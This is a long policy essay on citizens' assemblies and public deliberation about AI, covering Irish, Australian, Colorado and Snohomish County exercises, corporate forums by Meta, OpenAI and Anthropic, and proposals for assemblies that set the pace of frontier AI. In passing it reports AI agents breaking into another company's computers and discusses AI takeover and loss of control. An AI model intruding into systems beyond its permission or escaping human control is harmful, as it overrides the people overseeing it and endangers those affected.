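Between September and December 2024, IPPOSI, an Irish alliance of patient groups, scientists and industry, brought together 24 people chosen to reflect the population to consider AI in health care. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that the jurors examined expert evidence over 12 weeks, partly online, and that this was IPPOSI's third deliberation on a complex health topic. Research Ireland, the state research agency, records a public grant of €59,976 for the project in *Creating a 'learning' health system*. The agency listed the project as education for the general public, so the Irish government had paid for the jury without asking for its advice.

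The jurors were fairly enthusiastic about AI. They called it a "defining opportunity" for the country and, as Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025) reports, supported the early use of low-risk AI tools under human supervision to relieve pressure on the health service. But they also wanted strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Their 25 recommendations included an independent regulator and a commissioner for AI in health care. RTÉ, the public broadcaster, reported that they wrote an open letter asking the ministers for health and enterprise for a regulator and a five-year national strategy.

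Members of the Irish parliament have called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, like the earlier ones on abortion and climate, but the government does not appear to have convened one. Ireland has more experience with such assemblies than almost any other country, so doubts about whether the method can work there are unlikely to explain the delay.

Australia had already held a similar jury in March and April 2023. Thirty people deliberated for 18 days, mostly online, on whether health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease and, if so, in what circumstances. The National Health and Medical Research Council, a public body, funded the jury, according to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. In both countries the state funded the jury, but as part of a research or education project, and no health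 ministry had promised to reply.

### Colorado: a poll in public and a deal in private

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to regulate AI systems that help make important decisions about people. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab polled the public on the law's proposals, including consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of firms that build or use such systems. The law and the poll covered predictive software, such as programs that score job applicants, but not generative AI, such as chatbots.

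In the same month, Governor Jared Polis assembled a working group to rewrite the law, after legislators failed to agree on changes in a special session. The group, made up of experts from industry and from civil rights and privacy groups, met "behind closed doors", according to Mondaq's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). In March 2026 it unanimously agreed on a plan. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that anyone using AI for an important decision would have to tell consumers clearly, and that each firm's liability would depend on its part in what went wrong.

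The law that followed was narrower than the original. It dropped the specific duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" and relies on existing discrimination laws instead, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Firms that use the systems no longer have to carry out long impact assessments or maintain a detailed risk management policy.

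So two groups considered the same law at the same time, and the one with power over the result had no members chosen by lot. The outcome could still be legitimate, since an elected governor convened the group and both industry and civil rights advocates accepted the plan. But the group worked in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered the poll participants' opinions. The poll may be more useful for judging the result. Its participants gave their views on the original proposals after hearing arguments, so voters can see what informed citizens thought of the duties that lawmakers removed. The results for Colorado alone are rough, because only 52 participants lived there, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points.

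### Snohomish County: 35 recommendations to a council

The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, was the only one of these deliberations whose results an elected body had agreed beforehand to receive. After reporters revealed that local officials used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, the county council passed a resolution supporting an assembly. The non-profit Civic Genius ran it over three weekends in May and June 2026.

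Accounts of the Snohomish County assembly's size differ. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that Civic Genius wrote to 15,000 addresses and that 40 residents began work on 2 May. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026), both based on reporting from the sessions, give 29. If both figures are right, more than a quarter of the members dropped out.

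Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. The members heard from law and computing experts, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also acted out scenes, such as a caller with a medical emergency trying to get help from an obtuse AI operator. A recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. The members asked that county staff disclose when AI had helped answer an email, that humans make all final decisions, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaked. They also wanted a "human oversight board" of experts, residents and county employees to sort systems by risk and arrange audits.

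A proposal that AI should help employees and not replace whole departments received 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing. The organisers still included it in the final report, which lists proposals with more than 50% as having "broad support". The council can learn far more from this than from a list of successful proposals.

The remit covered only the county government's own use of AI. Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI, told KNKX that facilitators had been "very dismissive" when people raised the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to attach them as an appendix. Members also noticed that no county employee spoke to them. The county executive's office had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members couldn't question the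 people they were writing rules for. Council member Nate Nehring had wanted IT staff to attend.

Nobody published a survey of how members' opinions changed, but two members who started with opposite views described similar changes. A software engineer who had come to help the county use AI more began to think about its social effects. A self-described Luddite who had hoped to "stop everything" came to see its value for services such as translation. Both had agreed to be interviewed, so they may not be typical.

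The council received the report in July and formally recognised the members' work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Council member Jared Mead had said that the council probably could not adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it merely filed them away. The council does not seem to have voted on any of them by early December.

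### Meta and the industry forum

Several AI companies have paid for public input on their own products. They give similar reasons, saying that a private company should not settle questions about these products alone and that people in different countries may want different things from the same system.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used Stanford's deliberative polls for its Community Forums. Its second forum, in 2023, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, and panels of competing experts answered their questions, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Meta chose the subject. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that majorities accepted chatbots behaving like humans and drawing on a user's past conversations, as long as users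 knew.

These answers suited a company that wanted to offer personalised chatbots, though they came with a condition. It is hard to trace any change in Meta's products to them. Elsewhere in the company, staff were writing their own, more detailed rules. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after the reporter asked about them. The forum had not approved anything of the kind, but the episode suggests that it was far removed from Meta's decisions about what its chatbots could say.

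In 2025 Stanford's lab organised a joint forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for a person. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* announced the forum as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents". That overstates their role, since the companies kept the power to decide. One advantage of a joint forum over Meta's own is that a company that ignores the results can be compared with others that received the same advice.

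### OpenAI's grants and Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 the non-profit arm of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI suggested the kinds of question to address, such as whether an AI assistant should give medical advice or criticise public figures, and each team devised its own method. The company said at the outset that the results would not bind it.

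*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the method used by one of the teams. Participants answered questions online in their own words and rated one another's answers. Software then picked out the statements that appealed to people who usually disagree, a technique called bridging-based ranking. The AI model GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. The team tested the process on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. It took two weeks and cost about $10,000 for more than 1,500 people. About three-quarters or more supported the resulting policies.

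That comes to less than $7 a person, compared with €4,500 for each member of Berlin's climate assembly. But the participants did not meet, question witnesses or spend days on the subject, so the result is closer to a carefully designed survey than to an assembly's judgment.

In January 2024 OpenAI set up a small team to build public input into its models. The following year it surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its written rules. OpenAI itself chose which answers to act on, changing some of the rules and rejecting other suggestions.

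Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went furthest in turning public input into a working system. It already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to judge its own answers by. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on statements and add their own, without replying to one another. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 votes per person.

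The researchers then wrote a constitution from the statements with wide support and trained a small model on it. About half of the constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The new model did as well as one trained on Anthropic's list on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group.

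The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, as well as those on which the participants' two main opinion groups disagreed. The removed statements included one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that favoured individual liberty over collective welfare. A constitution can hardly include both, but leaving both out does not settle the question, because a model still has to respond somehow when a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests. Whoever trains the model then decides how it responds, perhaps without noticing. Bridging-based ranking carries the same risk, since it finds common ground by leaving out the disputes that people might most want a public body to resolve.

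Anthropic used the public constitution for research and did not adopt it as a whole. In March 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. The change is small, but it is the clearest case of a rule in a company's AI product that can be traced to public input.

### Did the sponsor make a difference?

| Exercise | Who paid for or convened it | Who set the question | Known result |
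|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | Government | Government and its contractors | Promise to pass the report on |
| Ireland, 2024 | Public grant to an alliance that includes industry | The alliance | Open letter to ministers |
| Switzerland, 2025 | University and a foundation | University | None yet |
| Colorado poll, 2025 | Stanford lab | Stanford lab, based on the law | None traced |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Non-profit, with the council's support | Organisers and council | Council received the report |
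| Meta forum, 2023 | Company | Company, with Stanford | No specific change traced |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Company's non-profit arm | Company and grantees | Later survey changed some rules |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Company and a non-profit | Company and the non-profit | One principle adopted |

The sponsor most visibly affected what participants were asked to discuss. The Colorado poll covered the legal responsibilities of firms that build and use AI. The Swiss members were free to propose a tax on AI providers and an independent auditor, and the Irish jurors asked for a regulator. The company exercises focused on how a product should behave once the company had decided to build it. Participants could influence Meta's chatbots but not Meta's liability for what they do. People who distrust AI companies mostly want outside control over them, which they don't get by helping to improve a chatbot.

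A company's control over its product can also be an advantage. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles without waiting for a legislature, and Stanford's work for Meta let large samples of people in four countries discuss an unfamiliar technology. None of the public deliberations has yet changed the law. A defender of corporate forums could fairly argue that a company that adopts one principle has done more than governments, which have adopted none.

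Who pays may matter because voters can punish a council for ignoring its assembly, whereas a company can publicise an assembly and keep only the advice it finds convenient. Petit and Oleart apply the word "citizenwashing" to public authorities, but their definition covers companies too. None of the company exercises is known to have stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do, although none was designed to do so.

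Hiring an independent university to run the forum removes some suspicion. Stanford's panels included competing experts, and the lab published the results. But the same lab ran Meta's forums and the industry forum, and an organisation that hopes for further commissions has a reason not to embarrass its client. Public money doesn't remove such conflicts either, as the changed experts in Belgium and the AI researchers who taught the Swiss members show. The main difference in the company cases is that the sponsor itself would bear the consequences of an unwelcome answer. A company that wanted to be believed could give the money to a body it did not control, let that body choose the question, and publicly promise to explain every recommendation it rejected.

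### Trust in decision-makers, and frontier AI

Of these exercises, only the Belgian panel appears to have published figures on trust in public decision-makers from both before and after. The figures come from 60 people, with no control group, and show almost no change in trust in the government or the EU. The Swiss organisers measured trust in companies and authorities before their assembly but reported no comparable figures afterwards. The Stanford polls were better designed, with control groups in the Colorado case, but they aimed to measure opinions about policies and products rather than trust. There is still no good evidence that deliberating on AI changes how much people trust those who build or regulate it.

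None of these deliberations focused mainly on frontier AI. The Colorado poll left out generative AI, the juries in Ireland and Australia dealt with medical tools, and Snohomish County's members considered software the county uses. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, but they asked people how a chatbot should answer, not how a company should test a dangerous capability or when it should delay a release. Anthropic also tried out the public's principles on a small model.

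The Belgian and Swiss remits were broad enough to include frontier AI, and the Swiss members came close to addressing it. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% concerned about job losses. In their preamble, the members call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. But their five priorities were the role of the state, education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible use, and none of their proposals deals directly with loss of control. They had four days to cover all of AI, and Switzerland has little power over the American and Chinese companies that build the strongest models, so they may have preferred subjects on which their own government could act.

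## What could an assembly on frontier AI usefully decide, and could it keep pace?

Switzerland on its own could not have enforced a rule on loss of control, and most of the 2026 proposals for assemblies on frontier AI try to avoid that problem by making the assembly international. Under these proposals, citizens would consider what the strongest models may do, how fast companies develop them, and who checks. Hélène Landemore, who defends selection by lot on grounds of diversity, made the two most detailed proposals, which give an assembly quite different jobs.

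### From a chatbot survey to a world assembly

Given several years, Landemore would hold meetings in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for this. Landemore doubts that several years are available, so in August 2026 she proposed a quicker, three-tier plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

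In the first tier, the companies behind the most popular chatbots would ask their users the same questions in the same week: what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and no government can reach that many people so quickly. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. They would also report results by region, so that Western concern for personal privacy did not hide the African and Indian interest in national control of data. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third, national and local assemblies would feed into a final global assembly, convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

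The result would not bind anyone. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. But the declaration gained its influence over decades, and Landemore proposes a chatbot survey because the world may not have even a few years. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips, though that threat is weakest against the United States and China, which depend least on other countries' AI.

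She accepts that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those documents instead of discarding them. Those corrections took a very long time, though, and the people left out had to win them from those already in charge. People who do not use a chatbot would be in a similar position unless the later tiers were free to rewrite the first draft completely.

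### The stag hunt

Landemore's second proposal concerns speed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models, and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that such agreement will not stop the race, because the companies fear one another and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. American companies and officials use the fear of China to resist binding rules at home, so ending the race between countries would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

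Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after the hare. In the AI version, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead one side gets by racing on.

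The table gives hypothetical payoffs for one side. The other side's payoffs are the same.

| | The other side slows down | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

If both sides slow down, neither gains by racing instead, since it would get 3 rather than 4. If both race, neither gains by slowing down alone, since it would get 0 rather than 2. Either situation can therefore last, and which one comes about depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the other side slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better only when p is above two-thirds.

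The threshold rises with the danger of being left behind. If slowing down alone were worth −6 instead of 0, each side would have to be 89% sure of the other and believe that the other was equally sure. An American president might be certain that China would like a shared slowdown, but a president who thought Beijing did not trust Washington would reasonably expect China to race.

All this depends on leaders preferring a shared slowdown to a lead. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing would be better whatever the other side did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which no amount of assurance helps. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), suggests that he would prefer the lead. The American public seems to see it differently. In the five polls Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77%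 of adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But people can think this without supporting a slowdown while China races on.

### A witness without powers of inspection

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to feel reassured, and a rival government has less. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

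Even an independent assembly would need good access to companies to tell reliably whether anyone was cheating. Suppose one side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is keeping to the agreed pace. Inspectors with full access catch nine cheats in ten and wrongly accuse an honest party one time in twenty. If they report no cheating, the chance that the other side is honest rises to about 90%, above the two-thirds needed. An assembly that has to rely on what companies choose to show it might catch only one cheat in ten. With the same rate of false accusations, its report of no cheating would raise the chance only to about 51%.

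An assembly could address the complaint about who controls the inspectors, though it cannot replace inspection. Members could choose the evaluators from a list, approve the thresholds, and receive the reports before the companies did. Governments would still have to give the inspectors access by law or treaty, and the main difficulty is getting Washington and Beijing to agree to that.

An older proposal would give members direct access to one company. In an article published by Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, Landemore refers to her and the philosopher John Tasioulas's idea of replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world, or having the assembly serve alongside them. Directors can ask for documents that no outside body would see. But members would get no information about the company's competitors, and if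 they took on directors' duties, they might have to keep what they learned secret.

An assembly could also discourage cheating. If voters punished a government for breaking an agreement that a respected assembly had endorsed, racing while the other side slowed down might be worth 2 instead of 3. Each side would then need to be only 50% sure that the other would slow down, not 67%. This works best where voters can remove a government, so it would restrain American leaders more than Chinese ones, and American leaders might notice that imbalance.

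### Four jobs, two of them suitable

Whether an assembly needs technical access depends on its task. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Xiyue (2026) distinguishes four tasks: setting values and acceptable levels of risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing the response to an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly.

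Xiyue considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to the first. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year, but carried a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone to kill 10,000 people. That risk averages ten deaths a year, so on average the model would save more people than it killed. A reasonable person could still refuse it, because one catastrophe seems worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or because the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. Engineers have no special authority on either point. The assembly can also take months without harm, because no system is offline until it decides.

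*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. A poll like this doesn't establish how long a pause people would accept, what would end it, or which benefits they would give up. An assembly could answer those questions after hearing from both a patient waiting for a drug and a researcher who fears losing control of AI.

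Diagnosing incidents is the task least suited to an assembly. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did in 2026, someone has to find out how it happened. Xiyue would leave this to specialists because it is urgent, members lack the necessary knowledge, and the details could help others repeat the attack. The Gelderland assembly met one day a month, and even daily meetings would not have given its members the skills to trace an intrusion.

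An assembly cannot choose how to respond during an emergency either, but Xiyue thinks it could set limits beforehand, so that officials can act quickly within bounds the public has already accepted. This matches what the experiment on lockdowns suggested about planning before a crisis. The limits would need the force of law, because an assembly's advice will not stop an official who believes a model is about to cause a disaster. They would also have to cover inaction, because officials who are told only what they may do remain free to do nothing when a powerful company asks them to wait.

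Reviewing past decisions suits lay people almost as well as setting limits does. Specialists have had time to establish the facts, and members judge whether people in authority did what they should have done. Criminal juries answer similar questions. Members would have to guard against judging by the outcome, since a reckless decision that happened to end well can look brave. It would be better to draw new members for the review, because those who had set the limits might be reluctant to find fault with them. A review is also of little use unless the reviewers can demand documents, which an advisory assembly usually cannot do.

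### Who counts as an expert witness?

Even an assembly that dealt only with values would need to know roughly how large the risks are, and specialists disagree widely about that for frontier AI. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Other specialists consider such warnings a distraction from harms that are already happening.

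Choosing witnesses is therefore a political act. Suppose worried experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and sceptical experts put it at 0.1%. An organiser who invites five of each can tell members the average estimate is about 5%. An organiser who invites one worried expert and nine sceptics can tell them it is about 1%. Both would be reporting their witnesses' beliefs honestly, and the fivefold difference would come entirely from whom they invited.

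South Korea handled disagreement by letting the two camps write their own briefing chapters and question each other's experts. Frontier AI has more than two camps. Some people fear losing control of AI, some think the companies exaggerate that danger for profit, some care most about jobs or surveillance, and some want AI to develop faster because of what it could cure. Organisers could ask volunteers on the sign-up form whom they would trust to explain the subject, group the answers, and invite a witness from each large group. Each witness could say what evidence would change their mind, which would help members judge the disagreement better than an average of the witnesses' views would.

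The experts' disagreement matters less for some rules than for others. A duty to report serious incidents would be a small burden if the sceptics are right and valuable if they are wrong, so members could recommend it without deciding whom to believe. A two-year pause would be expensive if the sceptics are right, so members would have to decide which experts to believe, and outsiders would look closely at who had invited those experts.

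### Secrets

Some of the evidence is also confidential. Companies protect their training methods, governments protect intelligence about rivals, and nobody should publish a security flaw before it is fixed. An assembly could ask inspectors with clearance to answer members' questions in general terms, or let a few members read the files under an oath of secrecy.

Either solution makes an assembly less believable to outsiders. The Finnish experiment found that people trusted a jury more when they read its recommendations and reasons. Members who relied on secret evidence could not give all their reasons, and would have to ask the public for the kind of deference that Lafont criticises. An assembly would do better to spend its time on questions that secret evidence would not settle, such as secrecy itself, including how long a company may keep an incident from the people it affected.

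### Keeping up

France's climate convention first met in October 2019, and the law that followed came almost two years later. That is a long time in frontier AI. Kornbluh reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. An assembly that spent a year studying one model would report after the company had replaced it.

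One way to keep pace might be a permanent assembly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of governing advanced AI by lot, proposes parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and global questions, another jury to settle conflicts between them, and a public record of every hearing. It argues that the system could be fast because panels can reconvene quickly. It also cites the European Citizens' Panels, which have brought together about 2,000 randomly chosen people from across the EU in ten panels, as evidence that such bodies can work across borders.

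Reconvening quickly helps only if the members remember what they learned. But members who stay on become less like the public, and lobbyists have more time to get to know them, as Landa and Pevnick warned about long terms of office. Staggered terms are a compromise. If 150 members served for a year and 50 were replaced every four months, at least 100 would always have four months' experience, and nobody would stay long enough to make a career of it. Paris already has a permanent citizens' assembly, which Claudia Chwalisz examines in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. But a city's assembly mostly considers things the city controls, and those change more slowly than frontier AI.

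The other reply is to write rules that stay relevant as models change. A rule about a named model will be out of date within months, but a rule that any model able to break into hospital networks must pass an independent test before release will keep applying to new models until someone changes it. Members would choose the abilities that worry them and the safeguards they want, and technicians would decide whether a particular model had those abilities. The weakness is that members can only list dangers that somebody has thought of. A standing panel could meet twice a year to consider new ones, which would take a few weekends rather than a whole new assembly.

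Deliberation is also not always the cause of delay. South Korea's president asked for a panel on the two reactors in June 2017, and it reported in October. The French assembly took less than nine months, and the government and Parliament took longer to act on its result.

### When AI runs the discussion

Landemore relies on AI for most of the speed, using it to consult people and combine their answers. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about AI in one week, which no team of human facilitators could have done.

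People are less willing to take part, however, if they know that AI is running the event. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in February 2025 with 1,850 Germans. They showed each respondent six tasks in running a deliberation, such as recruiting members, summarising arguments or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. They then asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part and how good the discussion would be.

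On average, respondents were 0.30 points less interested when AI did the task, and they rated the quality 0.29 points lower. These effects are modest, about 15% and 22% of a standard deviation. The loss of interest varied widely, growing by 0.13 points for each additional point of concern about AI's risks. It was about 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average and almost zero for someone two points less worried.

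Differences in people's willingness to answer a chatbot would be a nuisance on most subjects, but on AI policy they would distort the answer. Suppose half the public is worried about AI and half is enthusiastic, and 20% of the worried and 30% of the enthusiastic reply to a chatbot's questions. Enthusiasts would then send 60% of the replies. The organisers could correct this by weighting the answers, as long as they knew from a separate survey how worried the whole population was. A consultation that reached only chatbot users would have the same bias even before anyone declined.

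Respondents also objected to AI in some of the jobs most needed in Landemore's first tier, such as summarising contributions and combining opinions. They minded it much less as a fact-checker. The study is limited because respondents only read about these events. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that in another study, people who had experienced AI mediation preferred it to human mediation, so the reluctance may fade with use. But people deciding whether to accept an invitation usually have no such experience.

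Public opinion is not the only reason to be careful with AI summaries. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may fold these into a vague category or drop them, and nobody can easily check. He suggests showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them object. Landemore, who has a similar worry, cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She hopes that several models arguing with one another would leave a record people could inspect, though a few companies would still control all of them.

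Suspicion would grow because AI companies would own the software summarising public opinion about them. Human members could check the summaries by reading a random sample of the original answers and publishing what the model had missed. That would keep much of the speed, but it would give the first tier a human panel from the beginning, which Landemore's plan leaves until later.

### Global and regional assemblies

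The main precedent for a world assembly is the Global Assembly of 2021, an online pilot that ran alongside COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The organisers drew places at random, weighted by population, and recruited the assembly's 100 members through local groups in those places. The pilot showed that people without a common language can deliberate through interpreters. It had no power over the governments in Glasgow, and none of them had promised to follow its advice.

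Copying its lottery for AI could produce an assembly that American politicians would find easy to dismiss. If 100 seats matched the world's population, about 18 would go to Indians, 17 to Chinese people and four to Americans. That is fair in the sense that everyone on Earth would have the same chance of being chosen, but Landemore and Tang need the assembly to be a witness that the US government believes. The Chinese government could be just as suspicious if Western foundations paid for it.

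Regional panels could avoid some of this. The United States, China, India, the EU and others could each hold a panel on the same question, with the same core evidence plus witnesses of their own choosing, and publish the results side by side. If the panels agreed on a limit, no government could say foreigners had written it. If they disagreed, negotiators would at least know where. But outsiders could not be sure that members of the Chinese panel felt free to contradict their government, so Americans would have less reason to trust its result than the Chinese would have to trust an American one.

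### The Citizens' Track at the UN

Organisers have made more progress with a modest version of the idea. In March 2026 more than 50 people joined the first meeting of a project to connect public deliberation with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments. Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for people to have a say over data, describes the resulting Citizens' Track as an interface between the Dialogue and existing assemblies in *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). According to its *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), the organisers want to learn from the first global citizens' track on climate, launched at the COP30 conference.

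The design's two main parts are global deliberation that feeds directly into international talks and a network of community assemblies that local groups hold themselves, with shared evidence and guidance. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) recommends building links between the two. Community assemblies are cheap, they can start at once, and people can discuss AI where it affects them. But if anyone can organise or attend one, they will attract the same kind of people as the open meetings of "GM Nation?", and negotiators could not treat their conclusions as public opinion. Negotiators could treat the global part's conclusions that way only if its participants were chosen by lottery.

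The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. On the sidelines, the Citizens' Track launched a white paper warning that AI rules made without the public risked a crisis of legitimacy (MLex, *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis*, 2026). It also held sessions during a day of events for companies, charities and researchers (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The recurring themes that CADE lists from the official summary include human rights, capacity in poorer countries and cooperation with "stakeholders", but not citizens' assemblies. By September the Citizens' Track was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies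 and had sent the UN recommendations for the 2027 Dialogue, but it is still a campaign that no government has to answer.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Governments may reach an agreement on AI elsewhere first. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents to them. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good.

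The public thus receives information and is meant to become confident, but has no part in the decisions. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", a respectable position close to Himmelreich's. But a government that makes public confidence a goal can be tempted to pursue it through reassurance, which distrustful people would have good reason to resist.

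The compact also faces the rivalry that Landemore and Tang describe. Chatham House, a British think tank, says in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Burnham needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

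An assembly would not remove those obstacles, but Britain could hold one without anyone's permission. The second guardrail leaves open which incidents a company must report, how quickly, and how much the public should learn. Lay people can judge all three questions, which are narrow enough for a panel to answer in a few months, as the Korean panel did. Ministers would have to commission the panel early in 2027 and promise a public reply before the G20 leaders met. Otherwise the panel could end up like Climate Assembly UK, which reported to Parliament with no promise from ministers to do anything with the result.
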